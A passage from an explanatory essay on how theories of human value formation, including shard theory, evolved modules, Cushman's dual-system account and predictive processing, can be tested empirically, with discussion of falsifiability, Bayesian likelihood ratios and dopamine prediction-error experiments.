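# How theories of human value formation can be tested empirically

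## What are the main theories of how human values form?

A theory of value formation explains how people come to care about things such as food, comfort, friends, children, status, fairness or a god. Philosophers argued for centuries over whether the mind starts out empty or has innate ideas, and modern theories continue that debate in a more testable form. Some psychologists and neuroscientists think that people learn most of their values during life, because a fairly simple innate system rewards certain experiences and so strengthens whatever led to them. Others think that natural selection gave the mind many specialised mechanisms, each of which motivates a particular kind of behaviour, such as caring for kin or avoiding incest. Other theories hold that people adopt many of their values from other people, or that a value is a kind of prediction.

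Everyone in the debate accepts that newborns have some innate likes and dislikes and that experience makes a difference. They disagree about how much innate structure there is and about how experience leads people to care about things.

### What counts as a value

The word "value" means very different things in different literatures. The best-known definition in psychology comes from Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, whose *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Values in his sense are deliberately abstract, which separates them from attitudes towards particular objects and norms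 about particular acts. He arranges the ten in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Achievement lies across from benevolence, for example, because seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others. Samples from 67 nations support the arrangement.

Shard theory uses a much broader definition of value. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), proposed the theory in 2022. CHAI's summary of their work, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), defines values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making". This includes a toddler's liking for juice and an adult's habit of thinking about friends only on Friday evenings. Schwartz would call neither a value, because his definition all but excludes goals that matter in only one kind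 of situation.

This distinction affects which evidence is relevant. A survey of how people rank benevolence against power doesn't directly show how anyone came to like juice, and an experiment on snacks may reveal little about benevolence. The broad definition is more useful for comparing the theories. It counts any lasting influence on what a person chooses as a value, from liking a food to caring about fairness. Schwartz's ten values are at the abstract end of this range, where people can name and rank their values on a questionnaire.

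### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, choices or thoughts that lead to reward become more likely in similar situations. Reward here means a signal inside the brain. A prize, a wage or a parent's praise strengthens behaviour only if it triggers that signal. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain algorithms and their bearing on AI safety at the Astera Institute, points out in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023) that a child may or may not find praise rewarding, and may even find it unpleasant. The reward function is the brain's innate rule for turning situations and bodily states into reward. For example, sugar produces more reward when a person is hungry than when they are full.

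The simplest learning rule of this kind fits on one line:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V is the stored value of a situation, or of an action in that situation, r is the reward received, and V′ is the stored value of whatever comes next. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one experience changes the stored value. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight given to later rewards. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of what comes next, minus the value the learner expected.

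Suppose a child tries a new fruit, with α at 0.2. Each bite brings a reward of 1 and nothing of interest follows, so V′ is always zero. The child starts with no expectation, so V = 0. The first bite gives a prediction error of 1, and a fifth of it goes into the stored value, raising V to 0.20. The error is 0.80 at the second bite and 0.64 at the third, which raises V to 0.36 and then 0.49. As the errors shrink, V rises more slowly, reaching about 0.89 after ten bites. If the fourth bite were tasteless instead, with a reward of zero, the error would be negative and V would drop from 0.49 to 0.39.

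The term γV′ lets an event gain value from the situation that follows it. Suppose a child opens a lunchbox just before getting the fruit. Opening it brings no reward in itself, but it leads to a situation whose stored value is now 0.49. With γ at 0.9, the next opening raises the value of the lunchbox from zero to about 0.09 (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.49). With repetition, earlier events such as the school bell and the walk to the canteen can gain value in the same way. Theorists use the term credit assignment for the general problem of determining which earlier events or thoughts the update should strengthen when a reward arrives. The solution determines what a person ends up caring about. A child who gets fruit while sitting with a friend might come to value the fruit, the friend or lunchtime.

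A model-free learner works only from stored values, with no representation of why an action is good. A model-based learner keeps a map of which actions lead to which outcomes and uses it to pick the action with the best expected result. Experimenters tell the two apart with a procedure called devaluation. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, take it out of the apparatus, feed it until it loses interest in the food, and put it back. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, as a model-free learner would, because the stored value of pressing has not changed. Under others it stops, as a model-based learner would, because pressing leads to food it no longer wants. Rats and people seem to have both kinds of mechanism. Model-based choice is flexible but takes more computation than looking up a stored value, because the number of possible futures grows very fast with each step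 of planning.

The interesting case for a theory of values is when a learner comes to want a mere means for its own sake. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reviews the evidence and emphasizes a 2005 rat experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. The rats first learned that a neutral cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue, and the rats still pressed it. Habit cannot explain this, because the lever was new, and neither can anticipation of the sugar water, which the rats no longer wanted. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself. (His "reward function" includes acquired incentives as well as innate ones, so he uses the term more broadly than Byrnes does.) A rat's liking for a cue is far from a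 person's concern for justice, but the experiment shows that learning can create new ends as well as new means.

### Accounts built on reinforcement

Pope and Turner base shard theory on three assumptions. First, the cortex, the large folded sheet that does most of the brain's perceiving and planning, learns from scratch, meaning that its local wiring starts out close to random and its detailed content comes from learning. Second, the brain does self-supervised learning, building a model of the world without a teacher by constantly predicting its inputs and correcting itself. Third, the brain does reinforcement learning, in which innate circuits reward a limited set of things, such as the taste of sugar.

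Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby with a pouch of juice. Some juice gets into the baby's mouth, more or less by luck, and the innate circuitry responds to the sugar with reward. Credit assignment strengthens whatever was active in the brain just before, such as the movement of grabbing when a pouch is in view. At first the result is hardly more than a reflex. As the baby's model of the world improves, thoughts about where juice is kept also begin to precede rewards, so credit assignment strengthens them too. Eventually the child develops an influence on its decisions that favours any plan that leads to juice according to its model of the world, even when no pouch is in sight. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard. Several shards can be active at once, each favouring some plans and opposing others, and the situation determines which ones are active.

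The same account is meant to explain social values. In CHAI's example, a person sees a friend smile, which triggers reward and reinforces the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. With enough repetition, the person develops a friendship shard. On this view, genes had to supply only a brain that learns and some reward for smiles or whatever comes with them; they did not have to encode friendship itself.

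Shard theory is therefore not strictly a blank-slate theory. When a reader asked whether it amounted to a general learning algorithm plus some evolutionary nudges, towards friendship and eating when hungry and away from disgusting things, its proponents agreed. They reject the idea that values are themselves complicated pieces of genetic machinery. That leaves open how many nudges there are, which matters because each reward added to the innate list makes it easier to explain a given value but harder to distinguish the theory from its rivals.

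Byrnes shares most of the framework but proposes a much richer set of innate mechanisms. In *Two Subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), part of a series on brain-like artificial intelligence, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It learns from scratch, so its early outputs are useless to the organism. The Steering Subsystem, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds instincts that the genome specifies in detail, and it sends reward and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

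Byrnes uses this arrangement to explain why squirrels and humans want such different things despite having broadly similar learning algorithms. Their innate circuits reward different things. In his admittedly oversimplified example, squirrels are rewarded for burying nuts in autumn and humans for having high social standing. Some innate circuits bypass learning altogether. Mice apparently have a brainstem detector for dark shapes expanding overhead, which are usually birds, and it is connected directly to a circuit for running away.

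In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes a human reward function that covers pain, eating when hungry and "dozens of other things", including the social instincts behind compassion, spite, guilt and the sense of justice. He strictly separates these innate drives from explicit goals. Nobody has an innate drive to get out of debt, for example, because debt is a learned concept. A person acquires that goal through the interaction of innate drives with a learned model of the world.

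Byrnes acknowledges a difficulty for his account, which is that innate circuits have no obvious way to recognise a learned concept such as "someone is insulting me". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) offers a possible mechanism that combines crude innate detectors for visual patterns, learning in the amygdala and involuntary shifts of attention. He calls it a sketch, and it remains a hypothesis. His account handles differences between people better than a barer version of shard theory does. If innate reward functions vary, and the variation is partly genetic, then twin studies that find personality to be heritable are consistent with a theory of lifelong learning.

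Unlike Pope and Turner or Byrnes, the psychologist Fiery Cushman set out to explain a particular body of psychological data. His 2013 theory of moral judgment addresses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say that one should flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but only a small minority say that one should push a man in front of it to stop it, even though the number of deaths is the same. Earlier psychologists explained the difference as a conflict between reason and emotion. Cushman objected that each response requires both, because caring about five lives takes feeling and telling a push from a switch takes information processing.

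He proposed instead that the conflict is between model-based and model-free values. A model-based system works out the consequences of each action, so it favours sacrificing one person to save five in both cases. A model-free system relies only on the stored values of actions, learned from their past results. Pushing people has a negative value because it usually led to crying, anger or punishment, at least in childhood, whereas flipping switches has no such history. The two systems therefore conflict over the push and agree, or nearly agree, over the switch.

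Cushman extends the idea from movements to plans. People judge harm more severely when it is a necessary means to a goal than when it is a side effect, even when the physical act is the same. His explanation is that a model-free system can also attach value to the mental step of adopting a subgoal, and adopting "harm this person" has led to bad outcomes in the past, whereas adopting "divert the trolley" has not. He similarly argues that people condemn killing more than letting die because the brain stores values for actions much more readily than for doing nothing.

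Some of Cushman's evidence comes from an experiment in which he and three colleagues had volunteers perform pretend harmful acts, such as firing a replica gun at an experimenter or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Their peripheral blood vessels constricted, a bodily sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else perform the act or made matching harmless movements. Nobody expected an injury, so the volunteers seem to have been averse to the act itself. Most of them had presumably never shot anyone, which is why Cushman adds that people also learn the values of actions by watching others and by being told. But the experiment doesn't show that the aversion was learned, because an innate reluctance to strike a human body would produce the same constriction.

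Cushman also derived a prediction that he had not yet tested, which is a point in the theory's favour. If people judge an action by how harmful it typically is, they should condemn pushing a man with one's hands more than pushing him with one's buttocks, even with equal contact and force. To explain why a victim's distress is unpleasant in the first place, Cushman points to a similar model by the psychologist James Blair, in which the aversion to crying and other signs of pain needs no learning. This account, too, therefore relies on an innate social response.

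### Evolved modules

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who founded an influential school of evolutionary psychology at Santa Barbara, start with the problems that recurred for human ancestors over many generations and ask what sort of mechanism would have solved each one. Finding a mate, avoiding incest, helping relatives and trading favours without being cheated are different problems, and a good solution to one may be disastrous for another. They therefore expect natural selection to have produced many specialised mechanisms, or modules.

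The term "module" causes confusion because it has more than one meaning. *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program* (Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby, 2007) traces it to early artificial intelligence, where a module was a program organised to perform a particular function. In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it a stricter meaning, which requires above all that a module cannot use information from elsewhere in the mind. Ermer and colleagues reject that requirement, so evidence that a mechanism uses outside information counts against its being a module in Fodor's sense but not against the evolutionary claim.

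A module produces values partly through what Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues (2008), in *Internal Regulatory Variables and the Design of Human Motivation*, call internal regulatory variables, which are quantities that one mechanism computes and others use to set motivation. One example is the welfare trade-off ratio, the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare relative to their own. Someone who weights a friend's welfare at 0.5 will give up as many as 5 units of their own welfare to bring the friend 10. In this framework, people get angry at signs that someone gives their welfare too little weight, and the anger functions to make that person give it more.

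Tooby and Cosmides argue that experience calibrates the modules, so their theory leaves room for learning, though critics often suppose otherwise. For example, they and their colleague Debra Lieberman propose that the mind identifies siblings by estimating relatedness from cues that were reliable in the ancestral past, such as seeing one's own mother care for a newborn or living under one roof for years in childhood. The estimate then governs how much a person will sacrifice for the sibling and how repugnant sex with the sibling seems. On this account, natural selection determined which experiences affect the estimate and what the estimate influences.

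The modular account differs fairly sharply from the reinforcement accounts here. On the modular account, a child who watches its mother nurse a baby adjusts its estimate of kinship whether or not any reward follows. A reinforcement theorist has to find a history of rewards and punishments that would make siblings both dear and sexually repellent, or else add an innate reward that would do so. Byrnes would probably add the innate reward, and his steering circuits would then look much like Tooby and Cosmides's modules. They would still disagree about whether the concepts involved are innate, since Byrnes holds that concepts are entirely learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* notes that defenders of a massively modular mind typically credit modules with innate concepts and knowledge of their domain, even when they also think modules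 aid learning about it.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized shard theory from this tradition in 2022. He complained that Pope and Turner had taken a relatively blank-slate view of where values come from, passed over the genetic evidence, and given too little attention to bodily and religious values. His sympathies are with the adaptationists, but his main argument rested on heritability. Heritability concerns genetic differences between people, so a universal module would show no heritability.

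### Culture and prediction

People also get values from each other, though both main camps say less about this than one might expect. Rigoli separates two routes. In vicarious conditioning, a person comes to value an outcome after seeing it paired with someone else's reward. In what he calls imitative incentive learning, a person adopts the ends that someone else pursues. For example, a younger brother starts collecting stamps because his sister collects them, and after a while he wants the stamps. Rigoli suggests that evolution favoured the second route because it makes the most of social learning and because people who want the same things can cooperate more easily. Cultural learning easily explains why values differ so much between societies with similar genes and innate pleasures. It is less clear whether it is a separate theory. If children copy only because copying has brought them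 approval, cultural learning is a special case of reinforcement, and if they copy without any such history, the disposition to copy looks like one more evolved mechanism.

The most ambitious predictive-processing account, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, has no separate reward signal. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and works to reduce prediction error, which here means the mismatch between expected and actual input and doesn't involve reward. The brain can either revise the prediction or act to make it come true. A person whose brain firmly expects a body temperature of 37 degrees will shiver or look for a coat when cold. In this theory, a value is an expectation about one's own future states that resists revision, so a person who values honesty expects to tell the truth and acts accordingly. Evolution fixes some of these expectations and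 experience shapes the others. The theory is hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning by behaviour alone, because a strong expectation and a high stored value can produce the same act.

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit has used this literature to criticize shard theory. He thinks most of the theory's claims are true or nearly true, but that almost none of the true ones are original, because work on predictive processing and on the mind as a collection of agents had already described them. He finds the new claims somewhat confused, including the argument that the genome cannot access learned concepts, and he thinks the new vocabulary makes the older research harder to find. CHAI's summary gives some support to the claim that shard theory is unoriginal, since it names predictive processing as one of Pope and Turner's starting points. Originality has no bearing on whether the theory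 is right, but if shard theory restates older theories, results on those theories also count for or against it.

The table compares the accounts. The last column matters most for testing because it lists, for each account, the kind of experience that should change a person's values if that account is correct.

| Account | What is innate | What is learned | From what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory (Pope and Turner) | Learning algorithms; a limited set of rewards, such as for sugar | The world model and all the shards, from liking juice to friendship | Rewards, and whatever thoughts and situations came just before them |
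| Byrnes | Learning algorithms; an intricate reward function with social instincts; some direct reflexes | All concepts, explicit goals and plans | Lifelong experience under innate reward and other training signals |
| Cushman's dual-system account | A model-free and a model-based system; probably an aversion to others' distress | Stored values of actions and subgoals; a causal model of the world | Past outcomes of one's own actions, observation and instruction |
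| Evolved modules (Tooby and Cosmides; Miller) | Many specialised mechanisms, typically with concepts of their domain | The settings of those mechanisms, such as who counts as a sibling | Particular cues that were reliable in the ancestral past, with or without reward |
| Cultural learning (Rigoli) | Basic incentives; a disposition to take over other people's ends | Many of the ends a person pursues for their own sake | Other people's choices, and the rewards they visibly get |
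| Predictive processing | Some fixed expectations, mostly about the body | Most other expectations, including those that act as values | Mismatches between predicted and actual input |

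## How does a theory of value formation yield a prediction that could fail?

When Pope and Turner published shard theory online in 2022, a reader asked whether it made any falsifiable predictions testable by experiment, for example about biases or moral decisions. Turner answered that the best way to falsify the theory is through its assumptions. If the brain did no reinforcement learning, the reasoning behind the theory would fail. If evolved modules turned out to explain human motivation broadly, shards would probably play only a minor part in it. He saw little hope of testing the theory as a whole by experiment, because a person's shards should depend sensitively on their reinforcement history, the full record of which experiences brought reward and in which situations. Different histories could produce many different arrangements of values, so the theory doesn't exclude large ranges of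 values or actions. Turner thought that it shouldn't, since people do value very different things.

Testing shard theory's assumptions is a sensible start, but disproving an assumption does not always refute the theory. According to CHAI's summary, shards are products of reinforcement, so discovering that the brain does not use reinforcement learning would refute the theory. The assumption that the cortex learns from scratch supports the theory less directly. Pope and Turner use it to argue that genes cannot specify a fear of death, for example, because the location of the learned concept of death in the brain is not fixed in advance. If the cortex turned out to have detailed innate wiring, this argument would fail, but people might still learn nearly all their values from reward.

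Showing that a theory's assumptions are true proves even less, because rival theories can share them. Byrnes accepts both of these assumptions and still thinks people have dozens of innate drives. An evolutionary psychologist can agree that people learn by reinforcement which restaurants to go back to, and still hold that an evolved mechanism makes them care about their siblings. Turner's second case, in which modules explain most of human motivation, is the rival theory rather than an assumption of shard theory. To find out whether it is true, researchers have to work out what each theory predicts and check those predictions against evidence.

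### From the theory to an observation

The philosopher Peter Singer asks readers to imagine passing a pond where a small child is drowning. They could save the child easily and safely, but would ruin an expensive pair of shoes. Most people say they would wade in, yet few donate the price of the shoes to save a child in another country. Pope and Turner say shard theory can explain this difference. They suggest that people have mostly been rewarded for helping children face to face, perhaps because an innate circuit responds to smiles nearby. The pond would therefore activate the resulting shard much more strongly than a charity's letter does.

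An evolutionary psychologist can explain the same behaviour just as easily. The table sets out how each theory leads to the expected result.

| Step | Shard theory | Evolved modules |
|---|---|---|
| Core claim | Past reinforcement builds values, and the situation determines which ones are active | Natural selection built specialised mechanisms that respond to particular cues |
| Auxiliary assumptions | Nearby smiles are innately rewarding; most people learned to help face to face; a child in a pond resembles those occasions | Ancestors could help only people within reach; the relevant cues are the sight and sound of a child in distress |
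| Measure | What people will give up for a nearby child and for a distant one | The same |
| Expected result | More for the nearby child | More for the nearby child |

The auxiliary assumptions are extra claims that a theorist needs to derive an observable prediction from the theory. Neither theory contains the ones in the table. The measure requires further assumptions, because researchers can't put a real child in danger. They instead compare donations or ask people what they would do, and have to assume that these responses reflect how people would act.

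Suppose people had instead given up just as much for the distant child. The core claim and the auxiliary assumptions together imply the expected result, so its failure would show only that at least one of them is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all knowledge, arguing that a person can keep any statement by changing enough of the others. Here, a shard theorist could reply that the participants had grown up with charity appeals and had often been thanked for donating, while a module theorist could say that a photograph of a child is enough to trigger the mechanism.

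Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, propose two conditions for a falsifiable hypothesis. Its predictions must be concrete enough for some feasible observation to contradict them, and they must follow logically from the hypothesis. A prediction fails the second condition if the hypothesis could still be true when the prediction is false. Under both theories, the prediction about the pond meets only the first condition. But hardly any theory strictly meets the second, for the reason Duhem gave. Researchers can still state their auxiliary assumptions in advance and test them separately. If they had already established that participants' rewards for helping came almost entirely face to face, a shard theorist could no longer explain a failed prediction by pointing to charity appeals.

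The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to distinguish legitimate changes to a theory from attempts to evade failed predictions. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they change when a prediction fails. He thought this was reasonable as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and he called such a programme progressive. A programme is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures after the fact.

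Astronomy has a case of each kind. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it. The two repairs looked equally good when astronomers proposed them. This is a weakness of Lakatos's test, because it can take decades to learn which kind a repair is.

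### Is evolutionary psychology testable?

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of accepting any plausible story about what a trait had evolved for. They wrote that they would object less if, in any particular case, a lack of evidence could lead researchers to reject the approach. They were mainly criticizing research on nonhuman animals, but critics have made the same charge against evolutionary psychology ever since.

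Ketelaar and Ellis (2000), in *Are evolutionary explanations unfalsifiable?*, argued that the charge of unfalsifiability rests on a mistaken view of science, derived from Karl Popper, in which each theory is judged only by its own predictions. They preferred Lakatos's account. One evolutionary framework can produce several competing hypotheses about a topic such as sexual jealousy or family violence, and data can decide between them without refuting the framework. They judged evolutionary psychology to be progressive because it could accommodate anomalies and generate new predictions. Costello and colleagues single out the published commentary by Haig and Durrant, who also faulted the critics for relying on an outdated philosophy of science. The defence requires evolutionary psychologists to share one hard core of assumptions, and philosophers dispute whether they do.

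The framework has four levels. Lewis, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017) explain that the theory of natural selection is not itself a psychological theory, but researchers use it to develop middle-level theories about areas such as mating or parenting. They then derive specific hypotheses from those theories, and predictions from the hypotheses. Robert Trivers's theory of parental investment, a middle-level theory, holds that whichever sex invests more in the offspring will be choosier about mates. This fits the familiar pattern of choosier females, since females invest more in most species, but it also implies that males should be choosier in species where they invest more. Costello and colleagues report that this is true of Mormon crickets, red phalaropes and some pipefish and seahorses. They write that the theory would have been refuted if this prediction had been false.

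Costello and colleagues' example of a repair is less impressive. Early work predicted that women could always damage a rival's chances by spreading rumours that she was promiscuous. Later research found that the effect depends on what the men want. The rumours put off men who are looking for a long-term partner, but may make the woman more attractive to men who want something brief. This revision is good Lakatosian practice, as Costello and colleagues claim, if it predicts that the rumours will help her with the second group, because that could turn out to be false. But at one point they say only that the rumours could help her, and almost any result would fit that claim.

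An explanation for why a prediction doesn't hold everywhere can also be tested. Women's preference for men with resources suggests that wives will be more likely to leave husbands who fail to provide, but the evidence on divorce is mixed across cultures. Costello and colleagues point out that some laws prevent women from divorcing and that some wives stay for fear of violence. Both explanations are plausible, and if they are right, the prediction should hold more consistently in countries where women can leave freely and safely.

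Costello and colleagues also list three hypotheses that they consider refuted: that women's taste in men shifts around ovulation, that men commit rape because they lack access to mates, and that male homosexuality evolved because gay men helped to raise their relatives' children. In PsyPost's *Evolutionary psychology is unfalsifiable?*, Costello says that both commentaries published with the article support the view that the field's hypotheses are falsifiable. Academics in general are more divided. In a survey, 111 academics gave the claim that evolutionary psychology's theories are unfalsifiable an average rating of 2.89 on a five-point scale, close to the middle.

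The refuted hypotheses settle the dispute about individual hypotheses, but the disagreement about values is at a higher level. Costello and colleagues say that the middle-level theories protect the core of the programme from disproof. At the top they place evolution by natural selection, which nobody in this debate doubts. Natural selection also produced the innate drives Byrnes describes and the brain's ability to learn. The two sides disagree about how many specialised mechanisms it produced, so the success of evolutionary theory doesn't favour either of them. A failed hypothesis about ovulation is only weak evidence against the claim that there are many.

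### The matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, makes a more radical objection. She argues that researchers who explain present-day behaviour by an evolved mechanism must identify a prehistoric mechanism that natural selection favoured, then show that the present one has the same function and has it because it descends from the prehistoric one. She calls this the matching problem and thinks that evolutionary psychologists cannot solve it, because thoughts do not fossilise.

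Evolutionary psychologists often infer ancient mechanisms from the problems that ancestors faced. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (ProSocial World, 2020), Smith summarizes why she finds this arbitrary. Avoiding predators, for example, can count as one problem or several smaller ones, so the number of mechanisms depends on how the researcher describes the problem. She adds that ancient and modern minds might resemble each other only because similar experiences shaped the brain in similar ways in each generation, and a reinforcement theorist would say much the same.

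In ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?*, an evolutionary psychologist replies to Smith, who had used reading as an example of a complex ability that people learn. The psychologist concedes that if everyone could read, and nobody remembered a time when some people couldn't, reading would pass the usual tests for an evolved adaptation. But Smith accepts that the eye-blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because other mammals and birds have it. If comparison between species solves the matching problem for blinking, the psychologist argues, it can also do so for maternal care or the avoidance of infection. Comparison helps much less with abilities that only humans have, such as language. The psychologist also notes that adding a requirement to a theory makes it more testable, because the theory can then fail in one more way.

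The biologist Jerry Coyne also thought Smith's standard too strict. In *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), he argued that comparisons with other primates, and tests such as whether less promiscuous males have fewer offspring, can gradually raise confidence in a hypothesis. Costello and colleagues list Coyne among those who had earlier accused evolutionary psychology of being unfalsifiable, so he is hardly a partisan of the field.

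Smith had anticipated the point about other species and answered that none is closely enough related to humans and that the relevant behaviours differ too much between species. Her answer seems wrong for maternal care, which all mammals show in some form, but it raises a serious difficulty for values such as devotion to a god or fairness between strangers.

Much of the disagreement about value formation, however, concerns how people's minds work now. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides claim that children who saw their mother care for a newborn will sacrifice more for that sibling. Researchers can test this without knowing anything about prehistoric minds. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that such an experiment cannot show that natural selection produced the mechanism. But evidence that the mechanism doesn't exist would also be evidence against the claim that it evolved.

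### How much a result should count

A prediction can be perfectly capable of failing and still be no help in choosing between two theories. The usual measure of how much help it gives is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if one theory is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Bayes' theorem then says how far the finding should change someone's mind:

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

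Suppose shard theory and the modular theory both give a probability of 0.95 to the finding that people do more for a nearby child than for a distant one. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the finding doesn't change the odds between the theories. If the modular theory gave it 0.90 instead, the ratio would be about 1.06, and someone who started at 50% for shard theory would move to about 51%. People's responses to Singer's pond example are therefore evidence about how people behave, but they barely help us choose between the two theories.

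Suppose, as an invented example, that adults who did nearly all their childhood helping over video calls, and saw grateful faces only on a screen, now help a distant child on a screen at least as readily as a child nearby. Under shard theory this result is fairly likely, say 0.8, because their rewards came from helping at a distance. Suppose also that the module theorists have said in advance that the mechanism responds to physical presence whatever a person's upbringing, so the probability under their theory is only 0.2. The likelihood ratio is then 4 in favour of shard theory, and someone who started at even odds should now be 80% confident in it. If the adults had favoured the nearby child instead, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter, and the same person should be 80% confident in modules. The test is discriminating because the probability of each result differs clearly between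 the two theories.

Doubts about the auxiliary assumptions weaken the test. Say there is a 30% chance that the set-up is flawed, perhaps because the children's parents were in the room and praised them, and that each result would then have a 50% chance under both theories. The probability of the finding under shard theory is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Under the modular theory it is 0.29. The ratio falls from 4 to about 2.4, and the final confidence in shard theory falls from 80% to 71%.

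By the same numbers, if shard theory is true but the adults favour the nearby child, the chance that something was wrong with the set-up rises from 30% to about 52%. A shard theorist would then have good reason to suspect a fault and check for one, but not to treat it as established.

### Does shard theory forbid anything?

Pope and Turner saw the risk that shard theory might explain anything, so they included a small test in their original article. They tried to use the theory to explain a made-up claim that people become more timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, and are therefore easier to sell things to and ask for favours. Most people have pleasant associations with sunflowers, and nothing about those experiences would have reinforced timid behaviour. Pope and Turner could find no history of reinforcement that would produce such a shard, and concluded that the theory doesn't explain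 everything.

The conclusion is correct, but it depends mostly on an assumption about ordinary childhoods. If the farmers in a village shouted at children who ran through the sunflower fields and were kind to the meek ones, shard theory would predict exactly this timidity. So the theory rules out values that have no suitable history, but very little when nobody knows the history.

Pope and Turner had also invented the claim, so they knew it was false. If they had read it in a respectable journal, they might have found an explanation quite quickly. For example, sunflowers tower over a person much as adults tower over a small child, and small children get approval for doing as they are told. That explanation is bad, but it uses the same materials as the explanation of the drowning child. The evolved-module account and common sense, like shard theory, also give no reason to expect timidity among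 sunflowers, so the absence of the effect hardly favours shard theory over them.

A fairer test would keep the answers from the theorists. Someone else could list claims about how situations change people's choices, some well established and some invented, and ask shard theorists to sort the established from the invented using only what is known about typical childhoods. Evolutionary psychologists and people with no theory could sort the same list. If the shard theorists did no better than the people with no theory, their explanations would add nothing to common sense.

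Evolutionary psychologists have a similar freedom to explain results afterwards. Costello and colleagues stress that the field predicts universal mechanisms, not universal behaviour, because the mechanisms respond to local cues. Supporters can therefore explain a failed prediction about a module by citing an unknown cue, much as shard theorists can cite an unknown childhood. Both theories can fail a test only when their supporters say beforehand which cues or rewards matter. Turner's doubts about experiments are reasonable for adults whose histories nobody recorded, but they apply much less to an animal whose rewards an experimenter has controlled since birth.

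## Could it be shown that the brain does not learn values by reinforcement?

Turner said that shard theory would fail if the brain did no reinforcement learning. The assumption that it does combines three claims: the brain has a signal that behaves like a reward prediction error, this signal causes learning, and people's choices are based on values learned from it. Some of these claims could be true and others false. The brain could have such a signal but use it only to direct attention. Or it could learn from the signal, but most of people's choices could come from memory, habit or instinct.

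Different evidence would refute each claim. If no brain cells responded more to a surprising reward than to an expected one, there would be no such signal. If switching those cells on or off at the right moment made no difference to what an animal learned, the signal would not cause learning. The claim about choice is harder to test, because a person who has often been rewarded for an action has usually also performed it often and can remember doing so. Researchers have to find situations where reward, repetition and memory would lead to different choices, and then see which choices people make.

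### The dopamine signal

Most of the evidence comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in many other parts of the brain. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the firing of these neurons in monkeys with the prediction error in a learning rule like the one for the child and the fruit. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) summarizes how the two matched. The neurons fired more when a reward came unexpectedly or when a cue that predicted reward appeared. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it fell when an expected reward failed to come.

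The learning rule produces the same pattern. The child's error is large at the first bite, zero once the fruit is fully expected, and negative if the fruit then doesn't come. The lunchbox produces a positive error because it appears without warning and leads to something valuable.

Between 55% and 80% of the neurons in those experiments behaved this way. Other groups have since found the pattern in other tasks and species, and with other recording methods. Dudhabhate and Costa think it is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. It is clearest in neurons that project to the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. Many other dopamine neurons behave differently. So the brain very likely has a signal of this kind, but the evidence doesn't support the popular idea that dopamine in general signals reward prediction errors.

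### From signal to learning

Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning, since dopamine activity might merely accompany it. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this with a procedure called blocking. A rat first learns that a sound predicts sugar water. The experimenter then adds a visual cue to the sound. Although sugar water follows both cues every time, the rat learns little about the visual cue, because the sound already predicts the sugar water and leaves no prediction error to learn from.

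Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics to switch on rats' dopamine neurons with pulses of light for one second as the expected sugar water arrived. If a burst of dopamine works as a prediction error, the rats should now learn about the visual cue after all, and they did. When the cue later appeared by itself, they spent more time at the sugar port on the first trial than rats that had received the same stimulation between trials, and more than rats that lacked the light-sensitive protein the technique requires. Over all three test trials, the difference was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

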